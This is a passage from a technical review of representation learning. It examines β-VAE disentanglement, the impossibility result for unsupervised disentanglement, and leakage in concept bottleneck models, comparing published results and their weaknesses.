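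Their theorem generalises this. It assumes a squared reconstruction loss and a code in which every coordinate is either precise or ignored by the decoder. In their tests, networks reached this state early, and the corresponding approximation to the KL cost was within 3% of the true value for at least 90% of training. In the best solutions under these assumptions, small changes to different coordinates move the reconstruction in perpendicular directions. Principal component analysis does much the same for linear models by finding perpendicular directions of greatest variance.

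Rolínek and colleagues tested the explanation by training a β-VAE with a full covariance matrix. Their score below is a variant of the mutual information gap, and the last column measures how far the decoder's directions are from perpendicular.

| Model on dSprites | Disentanglement score | Distance from perpendicular |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, diagonal encoder | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| VAE, diagonal encoder | 0.21 | 1.08 |
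| β-VAE, full covariance | 0.12 | 1.73 |
| Autoencoder without a KL cost | 0.09 | 1.62 |

The scores vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.15 for the diagonal β-VAE. Still, without the diagonal restriction, the β-VAE lost most of its advantage over a plain autoencoder. Compression seems to have helped mainly when combined with this restriction.

Perpendicular directions in pixel space don't have to match the factors a person would name. The mechanism also relies on factors having unequal effects on the image, but horizontal and vertical position affect the pixels about equally, and in Burgess and colleagues' experiment they always received equal capacity. Two diagonal directions would be just as perpendicular, so the theorem doesn't explain why the dSprites coordinates lined up with horizontal and vertical. Higgins and colleagues found such alignment very common but say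 that nothing guarantees it.

### When the target is a label

A β-VAE has to keep slant and thickness because it must redraw them, whereas compression tends to remove both from a digit classifier's code.

A diagonal encoder may not help either. In Kudo and colleagues' formula for an ideal VIB code with equally common classes, every active coordinate has the same noise variance, β. Rotating the active coordinates keeps the noise independent with the same variance, so a diagonal encoder can represent every orientation at the same rate. For ten digits, the theory therefore predicts nine active coordinates but gives no reason for each one to be meaningful. One coordinate might separate the 3s and 5s from the 1s, and another training run might split the digits differently.

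Some prediction tasks do favor one choice of coordinates over others. In the example with temperature and humidity sensors at β = 0.2, the best code has a noise variance of 0.06 for the temperature signal and 0.58 for the humidity signal, if each coordinate has a total variance of 1. A diagonal encoder that blended the two signals would need a higher rate to keep the same information about the targets. If the signals were equally informative, the noise would be equal and blending would not raise the rate. The objective thus separates directions by how well they predict the targets, which only sometimes matches the distinctions people make.

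### An impossibility result and 12,000 models

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) extends the rotation argument beyond Gaussian variables. It proves that for any two or more independent factors z with a probability density, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, although every coordinate of f(z) depends on every factor. For factors spread uniformly between 0 and 1, one such function converts each factor to a Gaussian variable, rotates the resulting vector, and converts each coordinate back.

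If one program draws images from z, another could start from f(z), undo f, and draw the same images with the same frequencies. A code that is disentangled for one program is tangled for the other, and a method given only the images cannot determine which program produced them. Choosing a different prior does not, in general, remove this ambiguity. Locatello and colleagues stress that learning may still succeed in practice, but only if the model's built-in assumptions suit the data.

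Locatello and colleagues then tested whether existing methods have such assumptions. They compared the β-VAE, a version with gradually rising capacity, and four methods that also penalize dependence between coordinates. They trained each method at six weights, with 50 random seeds per weight, on each of seven image datasets, for 12,600 models in total. All the models had ten coordinates and the same network architecture. They scored the models with six metrics, including the pairs test and the mutual information gap.

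Method explained 37% of the variance in the scores, on average, and including the weight raised this to 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed, which sets the network's starting point and the order of the data. A run with a bad weight often scored higher than one with a good weight because of the seed. Some of the 37% may also be due to the weights, because each method was tested with its own six weights and some sets may have been better chosen than others.

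This is a serious problem for anyone sweeping β to find readable coordinates. With one run per weight, differences between seeds could easily hide the effect of β. Researchers also cannot pick the best run without knowing the true factors. Locatello and colleagues looked for a link between the disentanglement scores and quantities computed without labels, such as reconstruction error and the KL divergence, and found no consistent pattern.

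They also tried choosing the method and weight on one dataset and using them on another. When only the random seed changed, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 80.7% of trials. On a different dataset, this fell to 59.3% with the same metric and 54.9% with a different one. The settings therefore matter, but those chosen on one dataset transfer poorly to another.

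The same study also found that a heavier penalty generally made random samples of the code less correlated across coordinates, as intended, but usually made the means more correlated. The only exception was a method that directly penalises correlation between the means. People nearly always inspect the means when they interpret a code, so a model can satisfy the training objective while the values they read become more entangled.

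The metrics also add some uncertainty. Five of the six tended to agree, strongly on some datasets and mildly on others. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), an extended version of the study, reports systematic differences between the metrics. Neither version found that representations with higher scores reliably let a later classifier learn from fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues did not test whether higher-scoring representations helped people, but they name interpretability as one of the more promising benefits to look for.

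All these models reconstructed their inputs, so the percentages may not carry over to VIB classifiers. A classifier also learns from labels, and the impossibility result applies only without such information. But a label identifies only one factor, so how the coordinates encode everything else is just as undetermined.

### Sparse and ordered priors

A prior that is not the same in every direction can rule out some rotations. Suppose each image contains a hat or glasses, but never both, and a code has one coordinate for the size of each. One coordinate is then zero for each image. After a 45-degree rotation, both are nonzero for every image, so a prior that favours zeros would penalise the rotated code more. This works because the factors occur one at a time. Every handwritten digit has both a slant and a thickness, so a sparse prior provides no similar pressure to keep them in separate coordinates.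 It might even favour the code that gives each image its own coordinate, which has fewer nonzero values per image than the readable code.

*Sparsity-Inducing Categorical Prior Improves Robustness of the Information Bottleneck* (Samaddar, Madireddy and colleagues, 2023) uses a prior that lets the number of coordinates vary between inputs in label prediction. For each input, the encoder outputs a Gaussian code and a probability distribution over d, the number of coordinates to use. The model samples d, keeps the first d coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The compression penalty is the KL divergence of the coordinates in use, averaged over d, plus a KL divergence that keeps the distribution of d close to its own prior. An input can use many coordinates if it needs them, but the penalty is then higher.

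The coordinates now have an order. The first is available for every input, while the tenth is active only when d is at least 10. Swapping them would harm inputs that use few coordinates. Samaddar and colleagues report better accuracy and robustness than with an ordinary VIB on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The number of coordinates in use varied with the digit.

The number of active coordinates is a helpful summary of how complicated an input is to the model. Ordering the coordinates does less to make each one meaningful. If most inputs used the same five coordinates, the prior would treat all rotations of those five alike, and only differences in the noise could distinguish the rotations.

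### Separating the amount of information from its arrangement

In a β-VAE, a single weight, β, controls how much information the code keeps and, indirectly, how the code arranges it. Higgins and colleagues found that an intermediate β works best. A lower value leaves the code room to spread factors over several coordinates, while a higher one leaves too little capacity for all the factors, so the code blends them. Larger weights also blurred the reconstructions and caused the code to drop factors that affect few pixels.

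Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, use separate settings for the two jobs. Their model, bfVAE, minimises

reconstruction error + β |KL − C| + γ KL(p(z)‖Πⱼ p(zⱼ)).

C is the target for the KL divergence, and β controls how strictly training enforces it. The last term is the total correlation, so γ controls how strongly training favors independent coordinates. When C and γ are both zero, this is the β-VAE objective.

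In one test, Lang and colleagues generated a table with 100 columns from six hidden factors. They trained each model ten times and reported the average results.

| Model | Accuracy in the pairs test | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| bfVAE | 100% | 0.39 |
| VAE with an extra penalty on total correlation | 100% | 1.28 |
| VAE | 99% | 1.35 |
| β-VAE | 64% | 0.56 |

The β-VAE reconstructed the data better than the ordinary VAE, which suggests that its weight here was below 1. If so, the bottom two rows are some evidence for compression, since the more compressed code was also much better separated. The bfVAE shows that a code can keep more information and still be well arranged, but it should have some advantage because it has more settings to tune and includes several of the other models as special cases.

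Lang and colleagues measured whether different coordinates affect different input features, using a score from 0 to 1 that does not require knowing the true factors. The bfVAE scored 0.91 on the artificial table but much lower on real data, with 0.08 on gene activity in tumours, 0.13 on football statistics and 0.12 on photographs of faces. A low score does not necessarily mean the model failed. A single gene can take part in several biological processes, so coordinates that correctly described those processes would affect some of the same genes.

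Even so, some coordinates were easy to name. For white wines, one coordinate mainly affected fixed acidity, citric acid and pH. Others were associated with chlorides, with volatile acidity, and with a group containing alcohol, density, residual sugar and total sulphur dioxide. The model supplied only the associations, so a person still had to recognise the first group as a wine's acidity profile.

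### Collapse on tabular data

A bottleneck weight that works for images can ruin the latent code for tabular data. In *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of VAE on four tabular datasets and the image dataset dSprites, with three seeds each. They varied one coordinate at a time across its usual range and measured the average change in the output, which they call causal effect strength. Their β-VAE used β = 4 throughout.

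| Data | Error at β = 1 | Error at β = 4 | Effect at β = 1 | Effect at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income records | 0.477 | 0.951 | 0.078 | 0.0003 |
| Credit defaults | 0.246 | 0.523 | 0.160 | 0.087 |
| Bank marketing | 0.297 | 0.791 | 0.130 | 0.029 |
| Wine quality | 0.361 | 0.867 | 0.173 | 0.056 |
| dSprites | 0.246 | 0.260 | 0.168 | 0.133 |

On the income records, changing any coordinate of the β-VAE had almost no effect on the output, so there was nothing to interpret. The wine model also kept little information about its input. Its error was 0.867, and always guessing the average would give an error of about 1, because each column of the wine data has a variance of 1.

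Roy and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. Neighbouring pixels largely repeat one another, while each column of a table tends to add new information. This fits the example of the 100 identical pixels, in which one bit of code reduced the loss by 100 bits. A bit that helps to predict only two or three columns reduces the loss far less, so it is worth keeping only at a much lower bottleneck weight.

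The scale of the weight probably matters as much as the type of data. Higgins and colleagues normalize the weight as βM/N, where M is the number of coordinates and N is the number of inputs. With a β of 4 and ten coordinates, the normalized weight is 0.01 for dSprites, about 0.4 for the income records, which have roughly 100 columns, and 3.6 for the wine data, which have 11. The same β therefore compressed the tables far more, assuming that the program summed the reconstruction loss over the inputs. This can't be the whole explanation, because the income model collapsed more completely than the wine model despite its lower normalized weight. Roy and colleagues tested only one β and suggest trying others to see whether the collapse is gradual or sudden.

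Lang and colleagues' β-VAE reconstructed the tables well but collapsed to a single informative coordinate on photographs of faces, where its error was 19.6, against 10.2 for the ordinary VAE. These results also count against any rule that β-VAEs suit images and fail on tables.

The collapse also made one of the interpretability scores misleading. Roy and colleagues measured modularity, which is high when each coordinate responds to only one group of input features, such as a person's education or employment. On the tabular data, the β-VAE had the highest average modularity of the five models, at 0.132, against 0.087 for the ordinary VAE. They explain that its few surviving coordinates had narrow roles. A score like this is therefore hard to interpret without the reconstruction error or accuracy.

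### Adding a little supervision

Defenders of the approach can reply that researchers don't have to rely on compression alone. The impossibility result applies to methods that use only unlabelled inputs, and researchers often have more information than that. Locatello and colleagues mention three promising kinds: groups of examples that share a factor, the order of frames in a video, and the effects of actions on the data.

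Suppose a researcher has images grouped into pairs that share a digit but may differ in thickness, and requires the first coordinate to be the same for both images in a pair. The code with separate coordinates for digit and thickness can meet this requirement, but the code turned by 45 degrees cannot, because a change in thickness alters both of its coordinates. The researcher never has to state which digit an image shows. They can also name the first coordinate because they know why the images were paired, whereas compression alone gives them no basis for a name.

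Labels can help after training too. Higgins and colleagues propose choosing β with a small labelled subset, or by looking at the images when there are no labels. The seed mattered so much in Locatello and colleagues' study that it would be better to use the labels to choose among individual runs. However, all six metrics in that study require either a substantial number of labels or access to the program that generated the images. A dataset of tumours or customer records may have neither, and people may not agree on what the underlying factors are.

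A prior can play a similar role if it expresses something true about the data, such as that factors occur one at a time. When scientists already know the relevant physical variables, they can check directly whether a code has recovered them. Some methods use supervision only to divide the code into parts. Pan and colleagues' disentangled bottleneck, for example, separates information about the label from everything else, but it does not assign meanings to the coordinates within either part. Concept bottleneck models go further by using labels to name each unit, so compression only has to keep other information out.

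## Does a bottleneck keep human-named concepts clean?

To build a concept bottleneck model, researchers choose a list of concepts, such as "black wings" or "medium-sized", label the training images with them, and train one unit of the code to predict each concept. A label predictor then uses those units to predict the target. Koh and colleagues gave the method its current form in 2020.

The concept labels discourage the rotated codes that cause trouble for a β-VAE, because a unit that blended wing colour with size would predict neither concept well. But the labels don't stop a unit from also encoding other information, and most of the debate about these models is about that extra information.

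### Concept units and interventions

The usual test is CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. A common version has 112 yes-or-no concepts, and the model must classify the species from its predictions of those concepts.

In joint training, the whole network minimises

label loss + λ × concept loss,

where λ sets the importance of getting the concepts right. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concepts instead, so the encoder has no chance to adapt its units to the target. Models also differ in what the units pass on. Hard models pass on a 0 or a 1, while soft models pass on a probability or an unbounded score.

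People can correct a concept bottleneck model by overwriting a unit, which is called an intervention. If the model misses the black wings in a blurred photograph, a birdwatcher can set the black-wings unit to "present", and the label predictor then predicts the species again. When a unit's score is unbounded, complete certainty would need an infinite value, so researchers usually set the unit to the 95th percentile of its values for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent".

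Leakage is information in a concept unit that goes beyond the concept it is named for. Take the four images of thin and thick 3s and 8s again, with "is an 8" as the only concept and both the digit and the thickness as the target. Suppose the unit gives these probabilities of an 8:

| Image | Unit's value |
|---|---|
| Thick 3 | 0.1 |
| Thin 3 | 0.3 |
| Thin 8 | 0.7 |
| Thick 8 | 0.9 |

With a cut-off at 0.5, the concept predictions are all correct. But the unit also encodes thickness, so the label predictor can identify all four images from a number that is supposed to mean only "is an 8". If a person correctly confirms that a thin 8 is an 8, the unit moves from 0.7 to 0.9, and the label prediction changes from thin 8, which was right, to thick 8, which is wrong.

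Real models show the same pattern. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained soft models on two binary concepts, with a target that was true if either concept was true. At λ = 1, the first unit's values already varied with the second concept and the target. At λ = 0.01, their distribution resembled the target's more than that of the concept the unit was named for.

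### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy misses leakage, as the four images show. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define it as the information the units Z hold about the target Y once the true concepts C are known:

I(Y;Z|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|C,Z).

They estimate this by training one classifier to predict the target from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the units together, then taking the difference between their losses. In the example, the difference is 1 bit, which is the information about thickness. On artificial data with 30 levels of built-in leakage, the estimates generally followed the true trend, though some were negative, which is impossible for true mutual information.

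Almudévar and colleagues instead measure how much information the units carry about a particular nuisance, N, such as thickness. They divide I(N;Z|C) by the entropy of N to get a percentage. Unlike I(Y;Z|C), this measure can detect leaked information that is irrelevant to the target, but it requires labels for the nuisance.

Parisini and colleagues propose two scores. Their concepts-task score compares a unit with its true concept:

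max(0, [I(Zⱼ;Y) − I(Cⱼ;Y)] / H(Y)),

averaged over concepts. In the example it is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Their interconcept score does the same for information that units hold about one another.

An older measure, the oracle impurity score, uses a small network for each pair of concepts to predict one concept from the other's unit. The score reflects how far these predictions differ from those based on the true concepts. It would be zero in the example because it only counts information about labelled concepts, and thickness is not labelled.

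Parisini and colleagues found other problems with the impurity score. It varied a lot when they recomputed it for the same model, and it was well above zero for hard, independently trained models, which they consider free of leakage by construction. They also measured how strongly each score correlated with the accuracy a model lost when they replaced all its units with the true concepts. Across eight datasets, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for the concepts-task score and from −0.06 to 0.82 for the impurity score.

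### A separate reference for each concept

The minimal concept bottleneck models of Almudévar and colleagues add a compression penalty to every unit. The quantity they want to remove is I(X;Zⱼ|Cⱼ), the information that unit j holds about the image beyond its own concept. It equals

E[KL(p(zⱼ|x)‖p(zⱼ|cⱼ))],

the average divergence between the unit's distribution for one image and its distribution over all images with the same value of the concept. The second distribution is hard to compute, so Almudévar and colleagues replace it with one they choose, q(zⱼ|cⱼ). As with the VIB rate, this gives an upper bound on the unwanted information:

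E[KL(p(zⱼ|x)‖q(zⱼ|cⱼ))] = I(X;Zⱼ|Cⱼ) + E[KL(p(zⱼ|cⱼ)‖q(zⱼ|cⱼ))].

Unlike in VIB, each value of the concept has its own prior, much as each label has its own reference in Fischer's method.

For a yes-or-no concept, the reference is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 3 if the concept is present and at −3 if it is absent. The unit has the same amount of noise, so the divergence reduces to a squared distance:

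½(μⱼ(x) − mⱼ)²,

where μⱼ(x) is the unit's mean for the image and mⱼ is 3 or −3. If a bird has black wings and the unit's mean is 2, the penalty is 0.5 nats. At exactly 3 it is zero. A standard Gaussian prior would charge 4.5 nats for that same mean, although a yes-or-no concept carries at most 0.69 nats. The separate references make the concept itself free and charge only for departures from it.

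The full loss is

label loss + λ × concept loss + γ Σⱼ ½(μⱼ(x) − mⱼ)².

The bottleneck weight here is γ, because Almudévar and colleagues use β for the weight on the concept loss.

Leakage should no longer reduce the total loss once γ reaches 1, because leaked information can lower the label loss by at most I(Y;Z|C), and the sum of the divergences is at least that large. But in the experiments, units still leaked at γ = 3 on one dataset. The program may have scaled the penalty differently from the formula, for example by averaging it over the units.

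### What cleaning costs

Almudévar and colleagues deliberately left out some concepts that the target depended on. One of their datasets, MPI3D, has images of objects that vary in seven known factors. The target was the object's shape, and the concepts were its colour and size, the camera height and the background colour. They kept only images in which these concepts and the object's horizontal position together determined the shape. Horizontal position therefore helped predict the shape, but they named no unit for it. On CUB, they used concepts from 12 of 27 attribute groups and treated the other 15 as nuisances.

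The minimal models were trained at three bottleneck weights on each dataset: 1, 3 and 5 on MPI3D, and 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3 on CUB. Leakage in the table is the percentage by which the units reduce uncertainty about the useful nuisances.

| Model | MPI3D leakage | MPI3D accuracy | CUB leakage | CUB accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
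| Minimal, low γ | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Minimal, medium γ | 6.7% | 46.0% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Minimal, high γ | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The plain concept bottleneck predicted shape almost perfectly on MPI3D, although its concepts contain little information about shape. Two hard models, which predict the target from concept values of 0 or 1, reached only 24.2%. The minimal model's 24.9% at high γ is therefore about the best accuracy possible with those concepts, and the plain model's other 75 points depended on leakage.

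The CUB results are milder and less certain. The leakage figures have standard deviations of about 1 point, so the fall from 3.8% to 2.4% could partly be chance. Accuracy was maintained at the two lower weights and fell by about 4 points at the highest. Leakage was harder to remove on CIFAR-10. With 64 of 143 machine-generated attributes as concepts, it only fell from 18.5% to 17.6% at high γ, while accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.5%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing leakage completely remains difficult on varied images.

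A small leakage percentage can still matter a great deal. On Shapes3D, a similar dataset of rendered objects, the minimal model at low γ leaked 2.5% of the information about floor and wall colour, yet it still identified every shape. At medium γ, leakage was 0.2% and accuracy dropped to 32.2%. The percentage is relative to all the information about the two colours, and a small part of that was evidently enough to predict the label.

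Information unrelated to the target was much easier to remove. The plain concept bottleneck's units reduced uncertainty about vertical position by 7.4% on MPI3D and about orientation by 20.6% on Shapes3D, though neither factor helps predict shape. The minimal models brought both figures to zero even at the lowest weight. The label loss does not counteract the penalty on this information, just as it does not keep an unused VIB coordinate from collapsing.

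Cleaning reduced concept accuracy on CUB only slightly, from 96.3% for the plain model to 95.8% for the minimal model at high γ. Almudévar and colleagues also compared the codes with the concept labels using centred kernel alignment (which measures whether images with similar labels have similar codes), a disentanglement score and a version of the impurity score. All three improved as γ rose. Across models, the alignment and impurity scores tracked leakage fairly well, with absolute rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.95 for alignment and 0.66 to 0.90 for impurity. Almudévar and colleagues suggest using these two scores to choose γ when the nuisances have no labels. Alignment seems the safer guide, because Parisini and colleagues found problems with the impurity score.

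Interventions also worked better, with some exceptions. Almudévar and colleagues replaced growing numbers of units with the true concepts on CUB, CIFAR-10 and AwA2, a collection of animal photographs. Plain concept bottlenecks sometimes made more errors after many corrections, as in the example of the thin 8. Minimal models at low and medium γ gained the most when only some concepts were corrected. On AwA2, where no model leaked much, all methods performed about equally. On MPI3D and Shapes3D, interventions barely changed accuracy because even correct concepts hardly predict the target.

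### A bottleneck that seems to be free

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) report more positive results in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*. They added an information penalty to several kinds of concept model on three datasets, and report both better accuracy and less leakage. They tried two versions of the penalty, one that directly estimates the information in the concept units and a simplified one. The table shows their results for soft, jointly trained models on CUB.

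| Model | Species accuracy | Impurity score | Impurity without the most predictive half of the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 70.8% | 4.69 | 16.29 |
| With simplified penalty | 72.7% | 2.01 | 13.26 |
| With estimated penalty | 72.6% | 2.00 | 13.23 |

On aPY, a dataset of everyday objects and animals, accuracy rose from 79.7% to as much as 86.0%. On AwA2 it hardly changed for this model and fell slightly for some others. Interventions also helped the regularised models more. As Galliamov and colleagues corrected more groups of concepts on CUB, these models improved steadily, while the plain soft model's accuracy dipped partway through.

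On CUB, longer training improved accuracy more than the penalties did. Training the plain model for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 100 raised its accuracy by 9 points, to 79.5%. With the longer training, the two penalties still raised accuracy further, to 80.6% and 81.0%.

Galliamov and colleagues' hard, independently trained model had an impurity score of 3.77, not far below the soft model's 4.69, although it should have had much less opportunity to leak information. So although a fall to 2 is probably an improvement, it doesn't show that more than half of the leaked information was removed.

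The gains are also hard to attribute to compression. Galliamov and colleagues varied β from 0.1 to 0.9, and species accuracy stayed between 72.2% and 72.9%. If the weight on compression matters, a ninefold change in it should have some visible effect. The sweep had no run with the same network and β = 0, so any positive value might produce the gains, or something else in the regularised models might be responsible.

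Galliamov and colleagues' estimates of mutual information raise a similar doubt. In a concept model that represents each concept with a vector, the penalties reduced the information about the image, as intended. But in the soft model in the table, the regularised versions held more information about the image than the plain one. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that the plain model compresses indiscriminately and discards useful features, and that the penalties make compression selective. That may be so, but the penalties still did not reduce the information in the soft model's units, which is what a bottleneck is meant to do.

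They also prove that the penalty tightens a bound on error for new data if β is small enough. For CUB's 4,796 training images and 95% confidence, β must be below about 0.002. Their experiments used 0.5, so the theorem doesn't explain the results.

### What the simplified loss penalizes

The algebra gives a further reason for doubt. In these models, the image determines a set of features, F, which then determine the concept units, Z. The intended objective is to maximise

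I(F;Z) + I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z).

The simplified version replaces I(X;Z) with I(F;Z). This is a valid upper bound, because the units depend on the image only through the features. But I(F;Z) already appears in the objective with a positive sign, so the two terms combine into

(1 − β) I(F;Z) + I(Z;Y).

For any β below 1, the objective now rewards information in the units. Galliamov and colleagues bound the remaining terms with their predictions and arrive at a loss of the form

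label loss + (1 − β) × concept mismatch,

where the mismatch is the KL divergence between the true distribution of the concepts, given the features, and the network's prediction. Nothing in this loss grows with I(X;Z). It is an ordinary concept bottleneck loss with 1 − β in place of λ.

Raising β therefore weakens concept supervision. Parisini and colleagues found that weak supervision increases leakage, so a higher β in the derived loss would, if anything, make leakage worse.

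The program differs a little from the derivation. It gives each concept unit a learned amount of noise and adds a reward of (1 − β) Σ ln σⱼ for making the noise wider. But the loss has no counterpart to VIB's μ² term, so the network can spread the means further apart and recover the information that the noise would otherwise hide. The reward also shrinks as β rises. In the first tests, the reward harmed training and left accuracy at 60.8%. Galliamov and colleagues then stopped its gradient from reaching the image encoder, and accuracy rose to 72.6%.

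The version with an estimated penalty does penalise I(X;Z), but it performed almost identically to the version that doesn't, so the gains most likely come from something the two share. Both add noise to the concept units and use extra layers to produce it. Noise alone can act as a regulariser, as it seems to in VIB, so a plain model with noisy units would be a useful comparison.

### Complete and incomplete concepts

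The two methods also faced different problems. A set of concepts is complete if the image has nothing more to say about the target once the concepts are known:

I(Y;X|C) = 0.

If a model's units contain only the concepts, its label loss can't fall below H(Y|C), the uncertainty about the target that remains when the concepts are known. The loss can go lower only if the units also carry information about the target that the concepts lack, I(Y;Z|C), which is the leakage that Makonnen and colleagues measure. Leakage has no benefit when the concepts are complete, but when they are incomplete, accuracy conflicts with keeping the units clean, whatever the method or weight.

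In the four-image example, a clean "is an 8" unit is enough to predict the target if the target is only the digit. If the target also includes thickness, cleaning the unit removes 1 bit of information about the target, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

Galliamov and colleagues used the standard 112 concepts on CUB, which are complete by design. The people who prepared the dataset gave every bird of a species the same concepts by majority vote, and each species has its own combination. Parisini and colleagues trained a classifier on those true concepts and got 100% accuracy, which fell to 83.6% when they removed a large share of the concepts. Almudévar and colleagues chose incomplete concepts for all their datasets, and on MPI3D the concepts alone gave only about 24% accuracy.

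This explains why a bottleneck could reduce accuracy in one study but not in the other. It also fits the last column of the table above. When Galliamov and colleagues removed the half of the concepts that best predicted the species, the plain model's impurity more than tripled, and the penalties now reduced it by only about a fifth. Parisini and colleagues found more leakage with incomplete concepts in 14 of their 15 comparisons.

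Completeness can't be the whole explanation, though, because one of Galliamov and colleagues' penalties doesn't compress at all. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same concepts, first with the full set and then with some removed, and use the same measure of leakage throughout.

Even when the concept set is complete, leakage can still help the model predict the label, because the model gets some concepts wrong. At 95.6% accuracy on 112 concepts, it gets about five wrong for each bird, and extra information in the other units can make up for those mistakes. Parisini and colleagues suggest that this redundancy is why units come to hold information about one another's concepts. They also found more leakage when the label predictor was too simple for the true relationship between concepts and target. A linear predictor is easier to inspect, but the encoder may move the missing complexity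 into the concept units, where it is harder to see.

### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that incomplete concepts are normal because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need. If accuracy matters, the model needs a route for other useful information to reach the label predictor. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control that route, and that leakage need not spoil interventions or the model's use of its concepts.

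Benign leakage, in this account, has two properties. Each concept's representation divides into a part that stands for the concept, which an intervention overwrites, and a residual, R, which it leaves alone. The leakage is sufficient if the residuals supply what the concepts lack:

I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C).

A concept is localised if overwriting its part of the representation changes only what that concept contributes to the prediction. A unit that encodes "is an 8" as 0.7 or 0.9 depending on the digit's thickness fails this test, because overwriting it also erases the information about thickness. A representation with one unit for the digit alone and a separate, unnamed unit for thickness would pass.

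To encourage such codes, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second label loss, computed after replacing all the concepts with their true values. The label predictor then works from C and R, and the lowest loss it can reach is

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C).

H(Y|C) is fixed by the data, so lowering this loss raises I(Y;R|C), which measures sufficiency. The proof assumes the concepts are already localised. Espinosa Zarlenga expects localisation to follow in practice because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the supplied concept is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

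The main experiment used 22 concepts from 7 of CUB's 28 concept groups. A hybrid model had 22 concept units and 500 extra units with no assigned meaning. The comparison model had only concept units and used independent training to keep leakage low.

| Model | Species accuracy | Concept score (area under the ROC curve) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent concept bottleneck | 47.6% | 93.9% |
| Hybrid with the added loss | 73.3% | 93.7% |

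The hybrid was far more accurate and almost as good at predicting the concepts. Interventions had almost no effect on a hybrid of this size without the added loss, but with it, accuracy rose steadily as Espinosa Zarlenga supplied more true concepts. The loss had a similar effect on several other leaky models and even worked on a network with no concept loss. Espinosa Zarlenga picked 22 of that network's units and overwrote them with the true concepts when computing the added loss. Each unit came to predict its assigned concept moderately well, with an average score of 80.8%, where 50% is guessing.

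Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the models' linear label predictors by counting, for each species, how many of the five concepts with the largest weights in the hybrid were also in the independent model's top five. The average was 4.31. Two independent models trained from different random starts shared 4.45, and a hybrid without the added loss shared only 2.01 with the independent model. By this measure, the leaky model used its concepts much as the clean one did.

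Results on other datasets were broadly similar but showed some limits. With 9 of AwA2's 85 concepts, some models that store concepts as single numbers started more accurate than the clean model but got worse as Espinosa Zarlenga intervened, because overwriting a unit destroys the leaked information it held. On SUN, a scene dataset with about 20 images per class, Espinosa Zarlenga randomly switched off 75% of the extra units during training so that the model would rely on its concepts instead of memorising images.

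### The reply for clean concepts

Defenders of clean units can accept all these results and still object that much of the prediction remains unexplained. The hybrid's accuracy was about 26 percentage points higher than the independent model's, and most of that gain presumably came through the 500 unnamed units. Comparing the five largest weights is a poor way to measure this contribution, because hundreds of smaller weights can add up to more than five large ones, and the unnamed units may also take larger values than the concept units.

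Parisini and colleagues argue that if correct interventions make a concept bottleneck perform worse, it has certainly leaked, but that improvement doesn't rule out leakage. Their example is concept embedding models, which have two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". An intervention selects the vector that matches the truth. On two of five datasets, the matching vectors held more information about the target than the others did, especially in models trained with interventions. Supplying a true concept can then improve the prediction partly because it selects a vector with more leaked information. Espinosa Zarlenga's added loss also trains models under correct interventions, so it could have the same side effect.

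The strongest objection comes from high-stakes uses. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatments from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts don't cover. If the model learns to store signs of spread in the tumour-grade unit, a doctor who corrects the grade may change the recommended treatment for a reason unrelated to grade. The doctor also can't see that the recommendation depended on spread.

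On this view, a clean model's low accuracy is useful because it shows the designers that their concepts are insufficient to predict the target. Leakage would hide this problem. Parisini and colleagues advise checking the concepts before training, by fitting several classifiers to the true concepts alone. If even complex classifiers predict the target poorly, the designers should add concepts or conclude that the dataset doesn't suit a concept-based model.

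Espinosa Zarlenga answers that a clean model with the same incomplete concepts explains no more than a well-trained leaky one and makes more mistakes. This is persuasive when more concepts are unavailable and someone will use a model anyway. It is less so in the cancer example, because a doctor may be better off with a visibly inadequate model than with one whose concept units mean something other than their names. Espinosa Zarlenga also sets aside the concern that leakage lets models exploit accidental patterns in the training data, arguing that all neural networks share this problem.

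The two sides use different terms, but their designs are similar. The hybrid model keeps most of its extra information in separate units, where it doesn't have to contaminate the named ones. As future work, Almudévar and colleagues propose adding an unnamed variable for whatever the concepts miss, while still applying the compression penalty to every named unit. Such a model could have both clean concepts and high accuracy. Its designers could measure how much it relies on the unnamed part by replacing that part with its average value and recording the loss in accuracy. If most of the accuracy disappears, the model has largely bypassed its concepts, which is the danger Parisini and colleagues see in unsupervised channels.

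## What is learned by giving each input feature its own bottleneck?

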